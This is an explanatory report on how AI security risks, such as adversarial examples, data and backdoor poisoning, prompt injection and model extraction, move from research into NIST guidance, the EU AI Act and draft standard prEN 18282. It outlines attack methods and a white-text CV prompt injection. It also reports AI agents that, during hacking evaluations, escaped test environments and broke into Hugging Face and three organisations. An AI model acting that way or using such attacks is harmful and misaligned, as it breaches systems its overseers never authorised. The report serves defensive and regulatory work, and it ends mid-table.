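# How AI security risks move from research concern to regulatory standards

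## What is an AI security risk, and what does codifying one involve?

An AI security risk is the chance that someone attacks an AI system, steals it or uses it to attack others, or that an AI agent itself breaks into systems, combined with the harm that would follow. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running code, opening web pages and using other software. Codifying a known risk means turning it into written requirements, so that an auditor or official can check whether an organisation meets them. For example, chatbots sometimes leak confidential data, and a clause could codify this risk by requiring a hospital to test its chatbot for leaks once a year and keep the results.

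In product safety, ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who draft safety standards, also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer that definition for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, by contrast defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms.

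The term "AI security" has broadened over the past ten years, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with specialists. Early researchers studied how an attacker might fool models that did one narrow job inside a larger system, such as recognising images or flagging fraud. As general-purpose language models arrived, from GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, the term also came to cover protecting the models themselves, judging whether they make cyberattacks more likely, and containing agents that might cause damage on their own.

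### Four kinds of risk

The oldest concern is an attack on the AI system itself. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from in order to change its behaviour. Prompt injection exploits the fact that language models receive instructions and other content as a single stream of text. The attacker plants instructions in that text, directly or through a document or web page, to make the model act against its intended use. For example, a job applicant could add a line to a CV, in white letters on a white page, telling the reader to rank this candidate first. A recruiter wouldn't see the line, but a model that screens applications might follow it.

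Other attacks extract information about a model's training data. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) lists model inversion, which recovers sensitive training inputs from the finished model, and membership inference, which determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

Theft of a model can mean copying its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Someone without access to the weights can also send the model many questions and train a rival on the answers, which researchers call model extraction. The training technique behind it, distillation, is common and legitimate when a company applies it to its own models. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using distillation to extract capabilities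 from American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests, some sent through proxies that hid who was asking. It alleges that this extraction breached the American companies' terms of use. Extracting capabilities this way is different from stealing weights, and a rule against one would not necessarily stop the other.

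In an attack carried out with AI, the model does what its user wants, and the victim is someone else. A common example is a fraudster who has a chatbot write a thousand personalized emails, each pretending to come from the recipient's bank. Gekker and colleagues add that AI tools speed up the search for software vulnerabilities for both attackers and defenders.

The newest kind of AI security risk is intrusion by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations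 during similar exercises.

These kinds of risk can combine. Someone who plants a prompt injection in a company's email to make the company's agent raid the company's file store has attacked an AI system and used it to attack the company.

### Security and safety

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns harm that nobody meant to cause, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to check for accidental errors. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because Eve can compute a new one for the altered version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Testing a model on ordinary inputs is like using the checksum. A good score doesn't show much about how the model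 would fare against someone searching for an input that breaks it.

A security failure can lead to a safety failure, and the reverse also happens. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can cause a crash, and a propagandist can exploit a model's predictable bias. Measures that improve safety or security can also weaken the other. Lin and colleagues point out that openness about how a model works helps engineers debug it but may help attackers find its weaknesses, and that training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate on normal inputs.

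People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 put malicious use under safety, as Lin and colleagues note. In its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), the network company Cisco adds accountability to the usual three cybersecurity aims of keeping data confidential, intact and available.

Agent intrusions are hard to classify by intent. Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and judged the episodes closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. By Lin and colleagues' definition, that makes them a safety problem. But they were security breaches for the affected organisations, which lost credentials and in one case database records to an intruder. Anthropic's follow-up a month later was titled *Improving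 our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Counting such intrusions as security risks is practical because the victim needs much the same defences whatever the intruder intended.

### The documents and their force

What people know about a risk reaches organisations through documents of very different weight. The table runs from the least binding to the most.

| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it, and how | What happens to someone who ignores it |
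| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research paper | Academics, company researchers, independent security testers | Peer reviewers, or nobody if the authors post it themselves | Nothing |
| Taxonomy (an organised list of named attacks or weaknesses) | Government institutes, non-profits, companies | The publisher, often after comments from users | Nothing, though others may misread their reports |
| Guidance | Government agencies, industry groups | The issuing body, sometimes after a consultation | No penalty, but awkward questions after a breach |
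| Code of practice | A government, or experts and companies that it convenes | The government or regulator endorses it; companies may sign | Usually nothing; where a law recognises the code, they must show compliance some other way |
| Technical specification | A committee of a standards body | The committee, by vote or consensus | Nothing, unless a contract or law refers to it |
| Formal standard | A committee of a standards body | National standards bodies vote, after a round of comments | As for a specification, and no certificate for those who want one |
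| Statute or regulation | Legislators, or officials to whom they have delegated the power | A legislature votes, or an agency completes a formal rulemaking | Investigation, orders, fines, sometimes removal from the market |

The three American agencies' advisory on distillation is guidance. It recommends countermeasures, but there is no penalty for companies that don't adopt them. ISO/IEC 42001 is a formal standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and organisations adopt it by choice unless someone with leverage over them insists. A technical specification looks like a standard, but a smaller group approves it, and committees tend to choose it when a subject is still changing. In the European Union, a "regulation" is itself a law, binding in every member state, whereas in the United States it is a rule that an agency makes under powers granted by Congress or a state legislature.

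The ranking is rough in the middle. Everything above the last row is voluntary on its own, and a code of practice that a statute recognises can matter far more to a company than a formal standard that no law mentions. Voluntary documents gain force in four main ways:

- A legislature can cite the document in a law, by ordering organisations to follow it or by treating those who do as compliant (the EU's version, for certain standards, is the presumption of conformity).
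- A government can write the document into its purchasing terms, so that a supplier who wants the contract has to comply.
- A company facing a lawsuit after a breach can offer the document as evidence that it took reasonable care, and some statutes promise a defence to firms that followed a recognised framework.
- Insurers can charge more or refuse cover, and large customers can buy elsewhere, if a firm cannot show that it complies.

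### Who does what

Practitioners and researchers find the weaknesses. This group includes academics, security staff at AI companies, and outside firms that attack a system with its owner's permission, a practice known as red-teaming. They can demonstrate an attack, name it, estimate how often it works and build a defence, but they cannot require anyone to use that defence, and a company may dispute or ignore their findings.

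A standards body is an organisation that writes technical standards by an agreed procedure. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide, while CEN-CENELEC and ETSI work in Europe. Their standards are useful because competitors, governments and other interested parties have all had a chance to contest the wording, and because auditors in different countries will interpret it in much the same way. Standards bodies have no power to punish, and they work slowly from what specialists already accept, which is a handicap in AI. Ziosi and colleagues find that existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow systems, which do one job, because committees largely developed them before general-purpose models became widespread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance and measurement methods, but it is not a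 regulator and does not enforce them.

A legislature creates duties and penalties, and a regulator investigates, interprets the law and issues fines within the powers the legislature has granted. Neither can settle a scientific question by order. Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems of managing frontier AI risk into three kinds: those where scientists or engineers disagree, those where new AI practices clash with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but organisations fail to do it. Law works best on the third kind, where it can compel organisations to act. Where engineers still disagree, a detailed technical requirement would be a guess, but a legislator can fund research or require companies to report what they see.

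People and firms move between these groups, which affects whose evidence ends up in the rules. Irregular, the company that ran the test environment in Anthropic's three incidents, sells security testing and auditing to AI laboratories and governments. Its staff helped write *AI Security Priorities*, which recommends more standards and auditing. The paper discloses that interest.

### From a risk to a checkable rule

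Four things must happen before a risk can become a rule that someone can check. This list organizes the cases but is not based on an established theory.

Codifying a risk requires naming it. A name lets people who have met the same weakness in different products recognise that they are discussing one thing, and it marks out what a rule would cover. The choice of name can also influence the rule. ABC News (2026) described one incident as a breakout, under the headline *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*. In Anthropic's own account, the models went out through an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open. Regulators who see the incident as an escape might write a rule about how models behave, while those who see it as a misconfiguration might write one about how laboratories build and inspect their test environments. The specialists whom Gekker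 and colleagues consulted ranked security standards seventh and a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective projects in AI security. Neither reached their list of the ten most important, although the exact rankings mean little because the workshop had only 14 people.

Codifying an AI security risk requires two kinds of measurement. Estimates of how probable and how severe the harm is help to decide whether a rule is worth having, and a separate measurement has to show whether a given organisation has dealt with the risk. Gekker and colleagues give the protection of model weights as an example. An auditor cannot test compliance with a duty to "adequately protect" them, but can inspect specified encryption, access controls and network separation. For monitoring systems, they suggest measuring the time taken to detect an attack, the rate of false alarms and the share of activity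 covered. They also cite the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% reported having a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them.

Specialists then have to agree on a countermeasure. Where no technical fix is reliable, a rule can still require a procedure, such as testing before release or reporting incidents within a set time. The countermeasure also has to suit the setting. Gekker and colleagues observe that duplicate hardware may be impractical outside critical infrastructure, while isolating software in separate containers could apply almost everywhere. Lin and colleagues warn that a patch for one weakness may create another, so rule-writers have reason to hesitate before naming a particular fix in a text that will take years to amend.

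Finally, the rule has to make someone responsible. One company may train a model, another build an application on it, and a third run the application, with outside vendors testing it along the way. Anthropic attributed its three incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access. Either company could have checked the connection, but neither knew it was open. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it were solely responsible, but regulators can't count on companies to volunteer this. Gekker and colleagues want standards to state who owns the data, the evaluations and the response to incidents.

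These steps can happen in a different order. A legislature may assign the duty first and leave a standards body to work out how to measure compliance. Until that body finishes, companies are responsible for meeting a requirement that has no agreed method of checking.

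## How did attacks on machine-learning models get from papers into European law?

Researchers published the best-known demonstrations of data poisoning and adversarial examples between 2012 and 2014. The European Commission named both attacks in its April 2021 proposal for an AI law, and both names are in the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024. In May 2026, a European committee sent out a draft standard on how to comply.

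### The first papers

Both attacks predate 2012. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces evasion to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. It dates the first known poisoning attack, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, to 2006. The papers of 2012 and 2013 contributed a general method for calculating damaging inputs using optimisation, the same mathematics that trains a model.

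In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked the support vector machine, a popular classifier that learns a boundary between two classes of input. They trained one on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. Then they copied an image of one digit, labelled it as the other and added it to the training data. A program adjusted the image's pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors, and recalculated the classifier after every step. In the runs they describe, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

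The set-up favoured the attacker. One image made up about 1% of the training set, and the attacker knew all the others. Biggio and colleagues concede that this knowledge is generally unrealistic, but suggest that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. The way in was realistic, because many companies train on material that outsiders supply, even though outsiders can seldom edit a company's database. Security firms, for example, collect malware from decoy computers, and malware writers can choose what to leave there.

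In 2013 Biggio and seven other researchers published *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model rather than its training data. The target models classified items as malicious or harmless. The attack starts with a malicious item and alters it step by step, in whichever direction most lowers the model's score for malice.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found a similar method for neural networks that recognise images, and coined the term "adversarial example". Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f give that label:

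minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The quantity ‖r‖₂ is the overall size of the change across all m pixel values, and the last condition keeps each pixel within its valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximation. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered version that people could hardly tell from the original and that the network got wrong. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image "ostrich".

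Szegedy and colleagues' results on transfer mattered more for security. They altered digit images to fool one small network, then gave the images to a second network with different layer sizes, which got 6.6% of them wrong. When they altered images to fool the second network, the first got 20.3% wrong. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. An attacker could therefore build an attack on their own model and use it, with some success, against a model whose internals they had never seen.

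In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues showed how to compute such attacks quickly, in only one step per image. They observed that no model yet resisted these attacks while matching the best accuracy on ordinary inputs. More than ten years later, Vassilev and colleagues still describe a trade-off between resistance and accuracy.

### Stickers on a stop sign

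In these experiments the attacker could set each pixel exactly, which nobody can do to an object in the street. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried to make an attack that would still work when distance, angle and light changed. They photographed real road signs under many conditions and added artificial variations in cropping and brightness. A program then searched for a single pattern that worked well across all the images. They confined the pattern to patches on the sign that looked like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce, and ended up with a few black and white stickers.

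The researchers tested the stickers in two stages, first photographing a stop sign from set distances and angles, then filming it from a car as they drove towards it. The stickers made the first classifier give the chosen wrong answer in 100% of the still images and 84.8% of the video frames. Against a second classifier, stickers succeeded in 80% of the still images and 87.5% of the frames. In one attack, the classifier classified a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

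These numbers are now dated, and even in 2017 they covered only a narrow case. The researchers had built both classifiers themselves and had full access to them. They didn't test a self-driving car, and the classifiers worked on pictures already cropped to the sign. A real car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, using a different kind of model called a detector. In October 2017 other researchers published a reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and colleagues answered that detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and that they had since extended the attack to one called YOLO. The original experiment is good evidence that a physical attack is possible, but it can't show how often anyone would try one or how many crashes would follow.

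People who attack deployed systems often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating how to alter them. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for American state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. A rule that required companies to test only against calculated attacks would miss most of these attempts.

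### NIST gives the attacks agreed names

NIST has worked on a common vocabulary for these attacks since 2019. That October, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) published a draft of *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which arranged attacks, defences and consequences in a hierarchy and included a glossary. Most of them worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They wanted the draft to inform future standards, but NIST never issued a final version.

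A new draft replaced the 2019 one in March 2023. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Oprea and Vassilev (2023) gave more space to mitigations and asked readers which of them were "likely to withstand the test of time". The terminology was still changing. The 2019 draft had used "oracle" for attacks that query a model to extract secret information, while the 2023 draft put them under "privacy". NIST published the final version on 4 January 2024. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) also covered generative models, including the large language models behind chatbots.

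The edition of March 2025 added a code for each attack, so that two people reporting the same thing can cite the same number. Evasion is NISTAML.022 and data poisoning is NISTAML.013. It also added a short section on the security of agents. The 2025 authors divide poisoning by what the attacker wants:

- Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything.
- Targeted poisoning changes its answers on a few chosen inputs.
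- Backdoor poisoning changes its answer whenever an input contains a trigger that the attacker has planted, such as a small patch in the corner of a photo.

NIST released the next edition, SP 2400-102, as a draft on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. It builds on the earlier editions but uses "SI", for super intelligence, where they used "AI" (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026).

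Like NIST's other guidance, every edition is voluntary, and the 2025 text includes a note that it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence.

### What the AI Act took over

The AI Act places some of its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission's proposal addressed attacks in the article's fourth paragraph, and the final Act addresses them in the fifth.

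| | Commission's proposal (April 2021), Article 15(4) | AI Act (2024), Article 15(5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the system must protect from outsiders | Its use or performance | Its use, outputs or performance |
| What measures must do about attacks | Prevent and control for them | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them |
| Attacks during training | Data poisoning | Data poisoning, and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) |
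| Attacks through inputs | Adversarial examples | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Attacks that extract secrets | None named | Confidentiality attacks |
| Weaknesses in the model itself | Model flaws | Model flaws |
| Qualifications | "Where appropriate", and suited to the circumstances and risks | The same |

The European Parliament had asked for most of these additions in its negotiating position of June 2023. The three new verbs probably matter more than the new attacks. A provider could read the 2021 text as a duty to keep attackers out and limit the damage, but the final text also requires a way to notice an attack and recover from it.

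Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and evasion are researchers' terms, and the Act briefly explains the first three in ways the early authors would recognise. The term "confidentiality attacks" comes from ordinary cybersecurity. Vassilev and colleagues note that specialists in attacks on machine learning tend to call these "privacy" attacks. "Model flaws" has no clear counterpart in NIST's list, which leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

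When the Commission published its proposal, NIST's taxonomy existed only as the unfinished 2019 draft, and the main terms had been common in research papers for years. The dates therefore don't show that the law took its vocabulary from NIST.

### The draft standard, clause by clause

Article 15(5) leaves open which measures are enough. To address this, JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes the standards supporting the AI Act, has drafted *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), or prEN 18282. The draft went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, more than eight months late. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue gives January 2027 as the publication date. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it will carry the presumption of conformity.

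The free sample of the draft contains the introduction, the scope (clause 1) and many of the definitions (clause 3). Clause 2 lists no other standards that a provider must apply. The sample includes only the headings of clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements, and readers must buy the draft to see the rest.

The scope repeats the third sentence of Article 15(5) almost word for word. Under the scope, the standard will also provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution is adequate. Some of the definitions have a longer history. JTC 21 lists "causative attack" as another name for data poisoning, and Biggio and colleagues used "causative" in 2012 for attacks on training data. JTC 21's definition, which it credits to the draft standard ISO/IEC 27090, also includes tampering with material that a finished model looks up while answering, whereas NIST's 2025 edition defines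 poisoning as an attack on training. A company could therefore correctly report an altered reference document as "poisoning" under JTC 21's definition, though the term would be slightly loose under NIST's.

Clause 5 sets up a framework that links vulnerabilities, threats and measures. The next four clauses cover the analysis:

- Clause 6 deals with circumstances, meaning where and how the system operates and which of its parts need protection.
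- Clause 7 deals with vulnerabilities, the weak points that an attacker could exploit.
- Clause 8 deals with threats, the attacks that someone might mount against those weak points.
- Clause 9 deals with risks, including which of them the provider can accept and how they feed into its wider risk management.

Clause 10, on measures, takes up about twelve of the draft's 55 or so pages. It has a part for each group of attacks in Article 15(5): data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Lawmakers largely settled that list before most organisations had used a chatbot. Each of the five parts goes through the Act's five verbs in order. "Detect" covers attempted as well as successful attacks, and "control" means limiting the consequences over time so that the system can keep running. A sixth part, on generative models including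 large language models, has no subdivisions and is at most a page long, although the draft defines prompt injection separately.

Clause 11 covers testing. Its headings include the points in a system's life that trigger a test, tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, red-teaming and acceptance criteria. Another heading covers what the tester should assume the attacker knows. This assumption matters because an attacker with a copy of the model can usually do more than one who can only send it questions. Clause 12 covers documentation. The provider must record its circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and the instructions it gives users.

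### A worked example: a poisoned credit score

Suppose a company sells banks a system that scores loan applicants. Every three months it retrains the model on repayment records from 40 lenders, and some of those records arrive through brokers. One dishonest broker adds fake borrowers who all name the same employer and repay on time. The broker then tells real clients to name that employer, and they get good scores whatever their finances. In NIST's terms, this is backdoor poisoning, and the employer's name is the trigger. The steps below follow the draft's headings, but the details are illustrative and do not come from the standard.

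Under clause 6, the company would list the repayment records, the software that processes them and the model as things to protect, and note that the model is retrained quarterly. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) identified models that learn from data collected during use as targets for poisoning. The vulnerability, under clause 7, is that the company accepts brokers' records without checking them. The threat, under clause 8, is a broker who earns commission on each approved loan. Under clause 9, the company would then estimate how likely an attack is and how much a bank could lose, and decide that it can't accept the risk.

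For clause 10 it might choose these measures:

- To prevent poisoning, it checks each record against a bank payment and caps the share of training data that any one broker can supply.
- To detect it, it looks for clusters of records that are suspiciously alike, and compares the model's scores with and without each broker's data.
- To respond, it stops the retraining and goes back to the previous model.
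- To resolve the problem, it deletes the false records, retrains and asks the banks to review loans that the poisoned model approved.
- To control the remaining risk, it tells banks to have a person approve any loan above a certain amount.

Monitoring the model's overall accuracy would not be enough to catch the broker's backdoor, which affects only applicants who name one employer and so might hardly change the average. Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning, by contrast, usually shows up in standard performance figures because it makes the model worse overall. Cleaning the data works less well when the attacker adds a few subtle records than when they control a large share of them.

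The company therefore tests its defences under clause 11 by planting false records in a copy of the training data and measuring how far they shift the scores. It might decide in advance that 500 planted records in a million must not raise the approval rate for marked applicants by more than two percentage points. If the rate rises by nine points, the system fails, and the company tightens the cap on brokers and repeats the test. It also runs the test each time it retrains the system. Clause 12 requires a written record that an official could follow from the first list of assets to the last test result.

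### What can a rule demand when no defence is complete?

The company in the example could do all of this and still miss a more careful broker. Vassilev and colleagues report that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers have for some ciphers. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and later attacks often break them. One research team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. Defensive distillation, a well-known technique, also failed against a stronger attack. If a standard had required that technique by name, providers would have had to keep using it after attackers knew how to beat it.

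Three types of defence against evasion have held up better, but each has drawbacks. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data, takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for changes below a certain size and only for some inputs. Formal verification proves that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer, but it doesn't scale well to large networks. Theorists are still working out how general the weakness is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines this question for a standard image-recognition design.

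JTC 21 accepts this in the principles at the front of its draft. In Principle 4, it states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. In Principle 3, it recognises that some techniques are not mature or available for every type of system. A provider that cannot reasonably use one of them can apply an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

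The credit-scoring company could need that principle. One defence against poisoning divides the training data into separate slices, trains a model on each and combines the models' votes, so a few false records can corrupt only a few votes. If the company tries this and finds that models trained on small slices score applicants badly, it could rely on payment checks and the cap on brokers instead, and record the failed trial in its file as the reason.

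This seems to me the right kind of rule for an unsolved problem.

An auditor can check whether a provider has identified the relevant attacks, tested against them, met a stated threshold and prepared to recover, though none of that proves the system secure. The weak point is the provider's justification, because nobody outside the company might read it before the system goes on sale. The Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems, including credit scoring. A careless provider could call an effective technique out of reach because it was expensive.

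If the acceptance criteria in clause 11.9 specify the attacks, the attacker's knowledge and the pass mark, two providers with the same weakness will get the same result. If each provider can choose its own pass mark, one could fail at two percentage points while the other passes at ten. But a single pass mark may not suit every system, because an error that is tolerable in one may be dangerous in another.

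A system that passes its tests at launch may fail against an attack invented six months later. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a shift to continuous monitoring and updating. The European draft has a clause on when to repeat tests during a system's life and an annex on how threats evolve. For the credit-scoring company, each quarterly retraining is an obvious time to test again, and a newly published attack would be a good reason to test sooner.

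## How does a European standard acquire legal force, and why are the AI standards late?

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has no legal effect yet. A standard of this kind gains legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. By October 2026, the Commission had done this for only one of the standards it had ordered for the AI Act, the one on quality management. Largely because of this shortage, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the security duties in Article 15, by at least a year.

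### From request to citation

A harmonised standard normally goes through six steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request listing the legal requirements to cover. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request for the AI Act, M/593 of May 2023, which covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It predated the final Act by a year, and the Commission amended it in June 2025 (M/613).
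2. Experts in JTC 21 draft the text. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out problems, but do not write.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. National standards bodies in 34 countries collect comments and vote on it.
4. JTC 21 revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish it, and every member has to adopt it unaltered as a national standard.
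5. The Commission assesses whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
6. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision and cites the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which article of the Act.

Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission explains means that public authorities have to disprove compliance. Suppose the cybersecurity standard has been cited and the credit-scoring company in the earlier example follows it, but an official suspects that the company's defences against poisoning are too weak. The official would have to show that the system breaches Article 15. Without the standard, the company would have to persuade the official that its own choice of defences was good enough.

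The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that a standard addresses, so following the quality management standard does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 15. The presumption can also be lost, because the Commission can restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if a member state or the European Parliament objects that the standard is inadequate.

### What can a company do instead?

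Even a cited standard is voluntary. A provider can design its own measures, or borrow them from NIST or ISO, and explain in its technical documentation how they meet the Act. Providers that do this lose the presumption of conformity, and some also lose the right to assess themselves. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. This condition doesn't apply to credit scoring or most other stand-alone uses.

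The condition also affects AI inside regulated products. A toymaker that follows the harmonised standards for toys can usually assess its own toy. When the toy contains a high-risk AI system, the toymaker can still do so only if it has also applied standards covering all of the Act's technical requirements for such systems. If even one of those standards were missing, the toymaker would need an outside assessor.

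Companies can also meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products. In 2026 the EU added a paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act to allow this. If a high-risk system meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities must treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, in so far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A company might therefore never need prEN 18282. But standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The first came out only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

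### Why do courts treat a private text as law?

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose national members sell copies of the standards. The EU's Court of Justice has explained in two rulings how these standards can still be part of EU law.

The first began with cracks in a youth centre in Dublin. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued Irish Asphalt, blaming the crushed stone it had supplied for use under the floors. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret a document written by a private body. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court held that it did, because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the drafting, the underlying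 directive set the standard's limits, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published its reference.

The Court also limited those effects. The presumption made it easier to market a product, but it did not determine whether the stone was of the quality a buyer could expect under Irish sales law. By the same reasoning, a bank that lost money through a poisoned credit score could probably still sue its supplier for breach of contract, even if the supplier had followed every clause of a cited standard.

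In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission had cited the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It reasoned that if standards are part of EU law, people need to be able to read them to know their rights and duties, and that this public interest outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interest. It did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard.

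Anyone who wants to read the quality management standard without buying it can therefore cite a strong precedent when asking the Commission for a copy. The argument doesn't obviously extend to prEN 18282, because an uncited draft is not yet part of EU law. This means outsiders have the weakest claim to see a standard while they could still influence it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) also records criticism of the process.

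### The missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline set in M/593. They also missed both dates that official documents give for the next deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while a timeline from the Council of the EU gives August 2026.

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed every new AI project that the Commission had not requested, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they adopted exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small drafting group of already active experts that would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without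 a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next edition, which JTC 21 would start preparing at once. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

The Commission also changed its own procedure. That December, ETUC reported that the Commission would check all the requested standards before the enquiry, so that JTC 21 would learn early if a draft was unlikely to be cited.

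The quality management standard, EN 18286, came first. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, dates the draft to 30 October 2025. National bodies did hold a formal vote on this standard, and the vote closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and the citation took effect on 14 October.

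EN 18286, a CEN-CENELEC draft, covers how a provider organises its work, with clauses on staff responsibilities, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An auditor can use it to check that a company has someone in charge of security and a procedure for dealing with a breach, but it doesn't specify how much poisoned data a model should withstand.

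### Where each standard stands

Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs the JTC 21 secretariat. The table draws mainly on its *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), which gives the standards' status as of 10 July, and on a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. In October the European Parliament still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development.

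| Subject | Number | Latest reported position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
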